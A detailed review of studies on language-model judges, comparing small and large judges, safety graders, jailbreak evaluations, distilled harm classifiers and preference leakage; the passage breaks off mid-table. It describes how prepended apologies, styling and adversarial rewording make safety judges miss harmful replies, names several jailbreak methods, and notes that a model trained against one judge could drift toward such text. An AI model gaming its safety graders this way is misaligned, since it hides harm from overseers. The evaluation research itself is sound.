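Using different models as judges helps more, but a panel of them still provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%.

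Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate before deciding. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% on LLMBar, far above Qwen3-4B alone but no better than GLM-5.1 alone (90.0%). The software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A, without recording how often, so some of the apparent improvement during debate may be an artefact.

### The smallest judges

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights. Each judge gave an overall verdict on two responses and said which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and harmfulness. The judges made each quality comparison with the responses shown in both orders.

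On these questions, the two smallest judges, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, chose answer B about 80% of the time. Since each response appeared equally often as A and as B, content cannot explain the preference. They gave the same clear answer in both orders on only 17% and 11% of the questions, compared with 27 to 64% for the other judges. Cao and colleagues excluded both from their main analysis of agreement between judges.

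*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning before the verdict can make up for a judge's small size. The study used Qwen3 models on the four parts of RewardBench and presented each pair of responses in both orders. The table shows accuracy in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
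|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The 0.6-billion-weight judge scored below 50% on hard chat and safety items even with reasoning. It gave no readable verdict in 7% of its hard chat replies and 4% of its safety replies. If the study counted those as wrong, the remaining verdicts were right about half the time, which is what guessing would give. Adding three to seven worked examples to the prompt raised its safety accuracy to 56 to 58%, which is still poor for a choice between two answers.

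For the larger two models, reasoning helped about as much as moving up one model size on some tasks. Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning matched Qwen3-4B without reasoning on hard chat and scored 10 points higher on maths and code, but 12 points lower on safety. Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B less biased. The share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 83% to 91%, and its consistency when the worse answer was made longer rose from 74% to 83%. Reasoning required 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation for this model, depending on the task.

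### What a higher price buys

Norman and colleagues sorted their 21 judges into three tiers: widely deployed models, cost-conscious models, and frontier and open models current in April 2026. These tiers only loosely follow price. The cost-conscious tier includes Claude Sonnet 4, which at $3 per million input tokens was more expensive than most models in the frontier tier.

A judge's price only weakly predicts its agreement with the correct labels. The rank correlation between price and kappa on JudgeBench is about 0.38, which could be chance with only 21 judges. A newer cheap judge can easily beat an older expensive one. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, cost $2.50 and had a kappa of 0.31, while GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, cost $0.15 and had a kappa of 0.69.

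Among models from the same company, the more expensive one usually did better, but the size of the difference varied widely. The table lists kappa for the more expensive model first, then for the cheaper one.

| Models | Input price | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 / $1.00 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | $2.50 / $0.75 | 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.37 |
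| GPT-4.1 / GPT-4.1-mini | $2.00 / $0.40 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash | $1.25 / $0.30 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o-mini | $2.50 / $0.15 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.33 |

Opus and Haiku were far apart as judges on JudgeBench, but an evaluator who compared them only on RewardBench would conclude that they were interchangeable. Rankings also changed between benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B placing fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

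All 21 kappas on MT-Bench fall between 0.38 and 0.51, although the judges matched the human choice 79 to 85% of the time. Chance agreement explains less than half of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With two equally common options, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the raw percentages leave out.

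The study switched off or limited built-in reasoning so that all judges worked under similar conditions. Reasoning helped the small Qwen3 judges, so the results may understate how well some of these models judge in normal use.

### When a smaller judge is good enough

Some mid-sized judges agree closely with larger ones. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, used GPT-5-mini to grade answers to questions about images. The judge checked each answer against a list of one to five requirements, such as whether it named the right device. On 250 answers, scores from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two larger judges' scores correlated at 0.90 with each other, so by this measure the smaller judges agreed with the larger ones almost as closely as the larger ones agreed with each other.

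The checklist probably explains much of the agreement, since it reduces the judge's task to finding specific facts in a text. The correlation may also overstate the agreement to expect elsewhere, because the researchers picked equal numbers of answers from each part of the score range, which tends to raise correlations. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that scored every answer 0.1 too high would still correlate perfectly with an accurate one. Human reviewers rated GPT-5-mini's judgments as mostly appropriate, but the problem cases often involved leniency or simple keyword matching.

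*JudgeProfile* also found sizes at which adding weights brought no improvement. These are the Qwen3.5 judges' accuracies on 11,765 labelled pairs from 17 datasets:

| Weights | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B | 122B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.9% | 59.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

The plateau after 27 billion weights may be partly an artefact. Cao and colleagues used the 27-billion-weight model to screen the response pairs, which could have favoured it. The two largest models also use only 10 and 17 billion of their weights for each token, so the 27-billion-weight model does more computation per token than either. But the best of the 21 judges, Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion weights, scored only 72.7%. People disagree about many of the preferences recorded in the labels, which limits how far any judge can improve.

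Small judges may also detect the relevant qualities but weigh them differently from the people who wrote the labels. Cao and colleagues left the 4-billion-parameter judge unchanged and used labelled examples to learn how much each of its 87 quality judgments should count. This raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 69.5%, about the same as the unadjusted 397-billion-parameter model. Using only the six most important qualities gave 68.6%, but still took twelve calls per pair, which offsets much of the saving from using a small model.

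Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and measured how often the verdict changed. Within a single model family, a judge's size did not predict how stable its verdicts were. Across the 25 judges they tested, ratings from one to five were the least stable type of verdict.

### Where the threshold lies

Recent open-weight models seem to need at least 2 to 4 billion parameters to judge ordinary answers. Smaller judges sometimes guess or choose an answer by its position, and asking them again does not help. The minimum size depends on the task, though. On PandaLM's everyday comparisons, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion, while on LLMBar even a judge with 32 billion was wrong on a third of the pairs.

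Other studies put the threshold higher. *PRIMEAPE* classed three of its twelve judges as having low validity, all of them small models (Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B). *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found that several models with at least 32 billion weights agreed strongly with humans on basic quality and security tasks, but only a few smaller ones did, such as Qwen2.5-14B. Detailed instructions and examples improved most models with 14 billion weights or more, but most smaller models could not use them. An evaluator who switches to a small judge may therefore lose the benefit of a carefully written grading prompt.

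No model size below the frontier appears safe when a judge has to solve a problem itself to tell which answer is right. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench, no better than Qwen 3 8B at 0.29, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. A model's generation and training can matter more than its size, and any size threshold will probably fall as small models improve.

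## Small judges in safety evaluations

General benchmarks measure how often a small judge agrees with people, but safety evaluators usually report a harm rate and often a ranking of subject models. An evaluator can test whether a smaller judge changes either one by having a small and a large judge grade the same replies. Two 2026 studies did this to check their own results.

### The same replies, two judges

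In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to resist jailbreaks and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the replies were harmless. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the replies from one of the trained models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE, with the same instructions.

| Jailbreak method | Harmless: GPT-4o-mini | Harmless: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same verdict |
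|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text (FlipAttack) | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 100% | 95% | 93% |
| Persuasive rewording | 98% | 93% | 92% |

The small judge was more lenient on all three attacks. Attack success rates were 0%, 0% and 2% according to the small judge, and 4%, 5% and 7% according to the large one. The gaps are only 4 to 5 points, but they account for most of the harm that either judge found. If each attack used the study's 100 held-out requests, the small judge flagged 2 replies in total and the large one flagged 16. McNemar's statistic would then be at least 10.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

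According to Liang and colleagues, the two judges differed on borderline replies, such as refusals that still gave some information on the topic. Claude tended not to accept these as refusals. There were no human labels, so the check shows that GPT-4o-mini is more lenient than Claude but not which of them is right. (The agreement figures also look slightly off. If one judge calls every reply harmless, its agreement with the other must equal the other's harmless rate, which is 95% for the nested-story attack rather than 93%.)

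GPT-4o-mini rated only 10 to 47% of the model's replies harmless before the training, so the choice of judge does not threaten the study's main result. The choice of judge matters more for comparing strong defences. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the model's weights scored 99 to 100% with the same small judge, so these scores do not distinguish it from the new method.

The second check found almost no gap. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) measured social bias with GPT-5-mini as the judge. In one example, a chat model drafts an email proposing how to split a company's shares, three times for a male founder and three times for a female one. The judge sees all six answers and rates the bias from 1 to 5. It also rates whether the question justified a difference, whether the answers openly discussed the bias, and whether the bias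 came from a refusal.

Claude Sonnet 4 re-scored all the answers that nine chat models gave to the 145 questions about sex. The differences between the judges were small and centred on zero, though GPT-5-mini, the small judge, was again slightly more lenient, giving the lower bias score slightly more often. The gap between the judges looked much the same on GPT-5's answers as on those of other models, which suggests that GPT-5-mini did not favour the model from its own company.

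Neither check isolates the effect of size, because the two judges in each pair come from different companies. The judges' release dates may help explain the different results. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and is much older than Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas GPT-5-mini is three months newer than Claude Sonnet 4. This fits the earlier finding that a judge's generation can matter more than its size. But the judges also had different tasks in the two studies, and two pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

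### Replies that only sound safe

Comparing judges from the same family shows the effect of size more clearly. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families, with at least one larger and one smaller model from each. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier.

Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. Various chat models answered them, which gave 2,303 pairs of replies. Three people labelled each pair, and the judges had to decide which reply was safer or declare a tie.

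Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then altered the replies in ways that should not affect their safety:

- They put an apology in front, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", and left the harmful text after it.
- They added a made-up source, for example a claim that the text followed Wikipedia and academic research.
- They added a closing offer to help with something else.
- They had a language model (Command R) reword the reply at greater length without changing its meaning.
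- They swapped the order in which the judge saw the two replies.

In the first test, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy of that reply, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. When the altered copy contained an apology, GPT-4 Turbo preferred it almost every time, which is the source of the often-quoted 98% figure.

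The second test is closer to a real evaluation. The judge compared replies from two models, and the experimenters altered all the replies from one of them. They measured how much this changed that model's win rate, the share of comparisons it won. The apology had a much smaller effect in this test, at most 15 points.

The table shows the results for apologies in both tests and for order in the second, listing the larger judge first. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the apology or, for order, the reply shown first.

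| Larger / smaller judge | Apology, copy of same reply | Apology, two models | Order, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B / 8B | +66 / +48 | +6 / +12 | +18 / +4 |
| Command R Plus / Command R | −2 / −49 | +1 / −8 | +13 / 0 |
| Mistral Large / Mixtral 8x7B | +39 / +40 | +1 / +5 | −12 / −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet / Haiku | +46 / +67 | +4 / +10 | −16 / −29 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o-mini | +83 / +76 | +13 / +12 | −15 / −23 |

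Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that larger judges are not consistently more robust. When judges compared two models, the smaller judge was less sensitive to order in three of the five families and more sensitive in the other two. Made-up sources lowered win rates by up to 8 points, with no clear pattern by judge size. Longer wording and offers of help had little effect.

For rankings, though, a preference for apologies is more serious than an order bias because, like a preference for length, it still favours one subject model when the judge sees each pair in both orders. The smaller judge did worse on the apology bias in four of the five families, and the two GPT-4o models were about equal. The study therefore gives some reason to expect more differential error from small judges, although its overall results on size are mixed.

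The reason small judges react more to apologies is uncertain. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that distillation from larger models may reinforce the tendency to treat an apology as a sign of safety. This sensitivity to apologies might explain part of GPT-4o-mini's leniency towards the jailbreak replies above, since the disputed replies included refusals that still disclosed some information.

Every judge agreed only modestly with the human labels, at 62 to 71%. Larger judges agreed with people more often than smaller ones, except in the GPT-4 and Command R families. High agreement did not guarantee robustness. People also tend to find apologetic replies safer when the apology is part of a real refusal, so a judge that has only learned to look for apologies can still agree with them often on ordinary data.

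When a run was repeated, even with the temperature at zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and Llama 3 70B changed 4.2%, compared with 0.3% for the 8B Llama. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no model's win rate moved by more than one percentage point.

### What juries changed

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. One jury contained the larger model from each family and another the smaller one. A third, called "Strong", had only three members. The researchers chose Command R Plus for its resistance to the inserted text, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with people. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B also had opposite order biases of similar size.

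All three juries, including the one made up of small models, agreed with people as well as, or nearly as well as, the best single judges. The Strong jury was the least sensitive to the alterations, but apologies and order still affected it.

A majority vote can only cancel biases that point in different directions. Llama 3 70B favoured the first reply by 18 points and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by 16, so these biases could offset each other. Both also favoured apologies, and the third member had almost no preference, so no member offset that bias. Of the 11 judges, only Command R clearly favoured replies without apologies. The Strong jury's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the experimenters selected its members using results from the same tests.

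### Output style and missed harm

To measure a harm rate, a judge has to label each reply by itself rather than choose the safer of two, and style can affect these labels too. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested commonly used safety judges and found that changing the style of the replies could raise the false negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. The false negative rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels safe, so sensitivity falls by the same amount.

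The formula from the second section shows how this could distort a comparison. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on model B's plain style and 0.66 on model A's style, with a specificity of 0.95 on both. If B's true harm rate is 10% and A's is 14%, the measured harm rate is 13.5% for both. A would look worse than B only if its true rate were more than 4 points higher. This example uses the largest effect in the study, and most style differences will matter less.

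Eiras and colleagues also altered the replies specifically to fool the judges, and some judges then labelled every harmful reply as safe. Ordinary chat models don't write such text on purpose, but a model trained to score well with one judge could drift towards it.

### The meaning of a policy or its wording

A safety judge also relies on a written policy that defines what counts as unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested whether verdicts depend on the policy's meaning or its wording. The judges read records of AI agents carrying out tasks and labelled each record safe or unsafe. The experimenters then changed the policy but not the records.

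A GPT-5.4 model produced three kinds of policy rewrite that should not change any verdict. The first changed the sentence structure. The second replaced words with equivalents, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions out of the individual rules and into a section at the start. Three annotators compared the rewrites with the original on six points, including the policy's scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and the model redid each of the others until it passed.

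Judges sometimes change a verdict even when the prompt stays the same. To measure how often this happens, the experimenters ran the original policy three times, then subtracted that rate from the rate of changed verdicts after they rewrote the policy. For contrast, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should turn many "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones.

| Judge | Background flips | Extra flips, same meaning | Extra flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
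|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The first four judges are inexpensive. The experimenters added GPT-5.6 Sol, a large model, to see whether scale helps, and it showed no extra flips. But chance could explain the 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, the only small judge from the same company, and the three judges with a clear problem all come from other companies, so the results don't show that size was the cause. Gemini 3 Flash returned unreadable output so often that the experimenters could use only 245 of its 300 records.

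The study nevertheless rates GPT-5.6 Sol as "fragile", because 31% of its flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear-cut records after a rewrite that kept the meaning. The share was 18% for GPT-5.4-mini and 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rating of GPT-5.6 Sol seems too harsh. Half of the records in that analysis were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, so flips scattered at random would be "unreasonable" about 30% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol flipped no more often after a rewrite than when rerun on the same policy, so its 31% probably reflects random variation between runs.

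When the experimenters scored each record and applied a pass mark, rewording the policy changed the pass or fail result for 2.9 to 7.4% of records. These are percentages of agent behaviour records, so they don't show how many subject models would change rank. They do mean that a harm rate could change by at most 7.4 percentage points.

Different judges changed their verdicts on mostly different records. The experimenters measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of records on which both changed their verdicts by the number on which at least one did. This overlap was below 0.20 for every pair of judges and below 0.05 for two pairs. If two judges each change their verdicts on 30 records, an overlap below 0.20 means they share fewer than 10. An evaluator who finds the fragile cases with one judge therefore can't assume the same cases will be fragile with its replacement.

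Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and audit dates, changed 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Describing safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour in the policy made three of the four small judges more lenient.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect than rewording the policy. Pairs of judges agreed on 63 to 88% of the same records, so switching judges would change 12 to 37% of the verdicts. By comparison, in the tests by Shewale and colleagues, storing the stronger 7-billion-weight judge at 4-bit precision changed about 5 to 6% of its verdicts.

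The judges also responded very differently to the lenient policy. Nearly all the verdicts that flipped went from unsafe to safe, so the measured rate of unsafe behaviour fell by 32 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 70 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. Two developers who relaxed their policies in the same way but used different judges could therefore report very different improvements in safety.

### Is 32 billion weights the minimum?

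The threshold of 32 billion weights for open models comes from *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. The study started with 37 chat models and tested them on 534 examples, all labelled by one person. Six of the eight sets of examples covered unwanted output, such as harmful advice, malicious code and successful jailbreaks, and the other two covered factual accuracy and similarity of meaning.

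The experimenters first eliminated seven models that could not reliably produce the requested output format. The rest needed an F1 score of at least 0.85 if they had up to 9 billion weights, or 0.90 if they were larger. F1 is high only if a judge catches most of the bad replies and raises few false alarms. Twelve models remained, and GPT-4o scored highest at 0.96.

The threshold at 32 billion weights is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Eight of the twelve remaining models were open, and five of those had fewer than 32 billion weights: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Mistral Small 24B. Only five open models with 32 billion weights or more were tested, and two of them were excluded. Mixtral 8x7B, with 46.7 billion, was not accurate enough, and DeepSeek-R1 32B was too slow for its accuracy. The threshold is therefore based on three models: Qwen2.5 32B, QwQ 32B and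 Llama 3.3 70B.

The lower pass mark for small models also complicates comparisons within a family. Gemma 2 9B passed and Gemma 2 27B failed, but the 9B model had a lower pass mark. Among the commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher than the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When prompts included worked examples, open models with up to 32 billion weights also often failed to give a readable verdict on the jailbreak set. Only 74 to 85% of their outputs had the right format, which left 5 to 9 of the 34 examples without a verdict. An evaluator who counts missing verdicts as "safe" would report a lower attack success rate.

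Large judges can lose verdicts for a different reason: they refuse to grade harmful text. Llama 3.3 70B refused more often than the others, and the experimenters had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini because content filters blocked the test material. The missing verdicts are probably mostly for the worst replies, where they distort a harm rate most.

Each judge's verdicts also had at least 95.5% agreement across five runs, and small models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o. Nearly all the judges did worse when asked to review their own first verdicts.

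All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer small models are better judges. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 picked the safer reply in 88% of pairs when it reasoned first. The minimum model size for basic safety judging is therefore probably now well below 32 billion weights, but the two tests differ too much to estimate a new minimum from them.

### Would a different judge change the ranking?

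None of these studies ranks the same subject models with a small judge and again with a large one, so the evidence on rankings is indirect.

Staab and colleagues came closest, since Claude re-scored answers from all nine of their subject models, but they report the differences between the judges rather than a second ranking. A small shift in their original scores could change the order. On questions about sex, GPT-5 had the lowest average bias score (1.41), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (1.50). Three models in the middle scored between 1.61 and 1.64, and another three between 1.81 and 1.85. If the second judge scored GPT-5 0.1 points higher relative to Claude Sonnet 4, the top two would swap places. Many of these positions were uncertain even with one judge, because each average has a standard error of about 0.07. A shift of 0.1 points would not change the order of GPT-5 and the most biased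 model, Qwen3-235B, which scored 1.95.

Rankings of attacks can also depend on the judge. The reversal for Best-of-N in *A Coin Flip for Safety* came from correcting one judge with human labels, but switching to a judge with fewer false alarms should have a similar effect.

The apology results give a rough idea of how close two subject models must be for the choice of judge to change their ranking. Suppose model A would win 48% of comparisons against model B on safety alone, but A opens a third of its replies with an empty apology and B never does. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, apologies on every reply added 12 points, so apologies on a third of them might add about 4. A would then win 52% and rank first. With Mistral Large, the same apologies would add less than half a point, and B would stay ahead.

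## Judges and classifiers trained on a larger model's labels

The small judges in the previous section were general chat models that followed a grading prompt. A developer can also distil a judge by training a small model (the student) to reproduce the labels of a large judge or panel (the teacher). The developer then usually checks how often the two agree on labelled replies held back from training. This check measures how well the student copies the teacher, not whether the teacher was right, and it gives little evidence about replies unlike those in the set.

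### What the agreement check misses

Suppose the teacher labels 900 of 1,000 replies correctly and the student gives the same label as the teacher on 970. Their agreement is 97%, but the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 87% to 93%, depending on how many of the 30 disagreements are new mistakes and how many are corrections. Ranking students by agreement can even put the worse one first. A second student that corrected 50 of the teacher's 100 mistakes and made no new ones would be 95% accurate, but it would rank below the first because it would agree with the teacher only 95% of the time.

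*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) avoids this problem by using the teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, to label only the training data and not the benchmark. That teacher was the best of the candidates, but its F1 score averaged only 0.517 across the harm categories, so a student could match its labels perfectly and still be a poor classifier.

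*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a particle physics paper, tested whether students inherit their teachers' mistakes by comparing distilled students with identical models trained without a teacher. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the model trained without one. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, so it can be worthwhile even when the student inherits some errors.

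Checking the student against a different large model helps less than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text. It tested three inexpensive language-model judges on 84 of each classifier's most confident errors. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

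Distillation may explain part of this, since some of the Decider's training labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closely related to one of the judges. But Jev's developer, TypeSafe, does not disclose its training data, so shared labels are only one possible cause. Some of Jev's confident "errors" are also debatable, because human raters disagreed with each other on most of those that several people had rated.

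New kinds of text cause a separate problem for any trained classifier. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that in a safety-classification contest, a small classifier called XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training set and 0.448 on the contest's test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) recommends leaving a whole dataset out of training and using it as the test, but warns that even this doesn't measure how the classifier performs against attackers who adapt to it.

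Some developers check their distilled judges against human judgments. *SAGE* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge of search results, distilled from OpenAI's o3, that costs 1/92 as much to run. Its developers measured its success mainly by its agreement with human graders.

### A panel of seven teachers

Jeon and colleagues make the best case that a small classifier can be enough. They trained two encoders, Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M, whose names give their size in millions of weights. An encoder reads the whole text at once and outputs a probability of harm, whereas a chat model generates its verdict one token at a time.

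The training labels came from the majority vote of seven judges on 563,216 replies. Two of the judges were safety classifiers (Llama Guard 3 and 4), and the other five were chat models with different grading prompts. If a judge failed to return a label, the majority vote of the remaining judges determined the training label.

The seven judges agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of Cohen's kappa to more than two judges) of 0.232. Much of the disagreement came from the grading prompts. The judges called Claude and StrongReject both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, yet their pairwise kappa was 0.033, barely above chance. SorryBench and AILuminate ran on models from different companies but had a kappa of 0.668. Agreement was lowest (0.095) for decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts and have the model combine the answers.

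A majority vote over such a panel mixes several definitions of harm and keeps the mistakes that most of the judges share. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

### What the filter leaves out

To get cleaner labels, Jeon and colleagues kept only replies that every judge called safe or at least five called harmful. This cut the set to about 307,000 replies and raised kappa to 0.805. Kappa rose because the filter removed replies the judges disagreed on, not because the judges became more reliable.

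The filter removed about 256,000 replies, including those that four of seven judges called harmful. It is stricter about safe replies, which are removed after one dissenting vote, while harmful replies can stay with two. The removed replies probably include many that mix refusal with unsafe help, which evaluators most need a judge to classify correctly. If one subject model writes more of these mixed replies than another, the filter also removes more of its replies, so the classifier is trained on fewer examples of that model's style.

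When repeated labelling gives a split vote, *DT-Guard* (2026) keeps the example and labels it "Borderline", so the classifier can learn that the case is uncertain.

Jeon and colleagues trained each encoder on both the full and the filtered labels, then compared the versions using test replies on which the judges strongly agreed. Filtering raised the F1 of Ettin-400M from 0.851 to 0.900 and that of Ettin-150M from 0.800 to 0.853. The researchers had planned to blame noisy labels, rather than the encoders' capacity, if filtering improved both precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (sensitivity). Only recall improved, rising for Ettin-400M from 0.750 to 0.896 while precision fell from 0.984 to 0.904. Filtering seems to have made the encoders more likely to flag harm, which is useful but does not meet the condition for blaming noisy labels.

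### Small encoders against large judges

The main test used 42,899 replies that four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave to prompts from two benchmarks not in the training data. The table's last column is Youden's J, calculated from the published figures. As in the second section, J is the share of a true gap between two subject models that a judge preserves if its error rates are the same on both.

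| Judge | F1 | Harmful replies missed | Replies flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.767 | 20.8% | 5.1% | 0.78 |
| SorryBench (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.706 | 11.2% | 7.3% | 0.86 |
| JailbreakBench (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.615 | 49.3% | 3.1% | 0.50 |
| Ettin-150M | 0.547 | 42.2% | 4.8% | 0.55 |
| Ettin-400M | 0.449 | 14.6% | 13.4% | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 65.8% | 3.5% | 0.32 |
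| Claude (Haiku 4.5) | 0.319 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 55.3% | 9.1% | 0.37 |
| StrongReject (Haiku 4.5) | 0.289 | 10.0% | 27.9% | 0.66 |

Both encoders had a higher F1 than four of their seven teachers, including Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights. Ettin-400M looks better for comparing subject models than its F1 suggests, because it preserves about as much of a gap between them as the judge with the highest F1 does. However, its many false alarms make its rates noisier.

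Ettin-150M shows that an average can be right even when many verdicts are wrong. It flagged 4.8% of replies as harmful, close to the true share of 4 to 5% implied by the published figures. It missed 42% of the harmful replies, and about half of its flags were false alarms, but these errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

These comparisons are tentative because it is unclear what the test labels measure. Jeon and colleagues describe them as labels of the prompts, assigned without checking the replies, so a proper refusal of a harmful prompt could count as harmful. But that description is hard to reconcile with a harmful share below 5%, because the two benchmarks consist mostly of hazardous prompts.

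The high-agreement part of the test set is no better as a benchmark, because the judges' own votes define it. The Claude judge's F1 was 0.319 on the full set and 0.999 on the high-agreement part.

Decomposition attacks were the hardest for the smaller encoder, which missed 50.6% of the harmful replies these attacks produced. Ettin-400M missed 11.6%. Both receive only the final question and answer, not the earlier steps in which the attacker split up the request.

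On the same eight-processor machine, Ettin-150M classified up to 245 replies a second and Llama Guard 4 about 1.3. At the machine's price of $22.03 an hour, labelling all 563,216 replies would take Ettin-150M under 40 minutes and cost about $14, compared with five days and about $2,600 for Llama Guard 4. The processors were old, and better serving software might narrow the gap. Even so, an encoder like Ettin-150M makes sense as a first filter, with a larger judge for conversations that span several turns.

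### Preference leakage

Subject models can also learn from a larger model, which becomes a problem when that larger model, or a related one, also judges them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The large models then judged these student models against each other on two benchmarks of general helpfulness.

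On one benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs beat one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. When Gemini judged the same answers, the model trained on GPT-4o's outputs won only 36.8%.

The leakage score measures this effect for a pair of judges. Let a be the first student's win rate according to its own teacher, and A its average win rate across both judges. Let b and B be the same quantities for the second student. Then

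leakage score = ½ × [(a − A) / A + (b − B) / B]

In the example, a is 55.1% and A is 45.95%, so the first term is 19.9%. Gemini's student had a win rate of 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o as judge, so the second term is 16.9%. The score is the average of the two terms, 18.4%. It is zero if the judges agree and negative if they favour each other's students.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores were:

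| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
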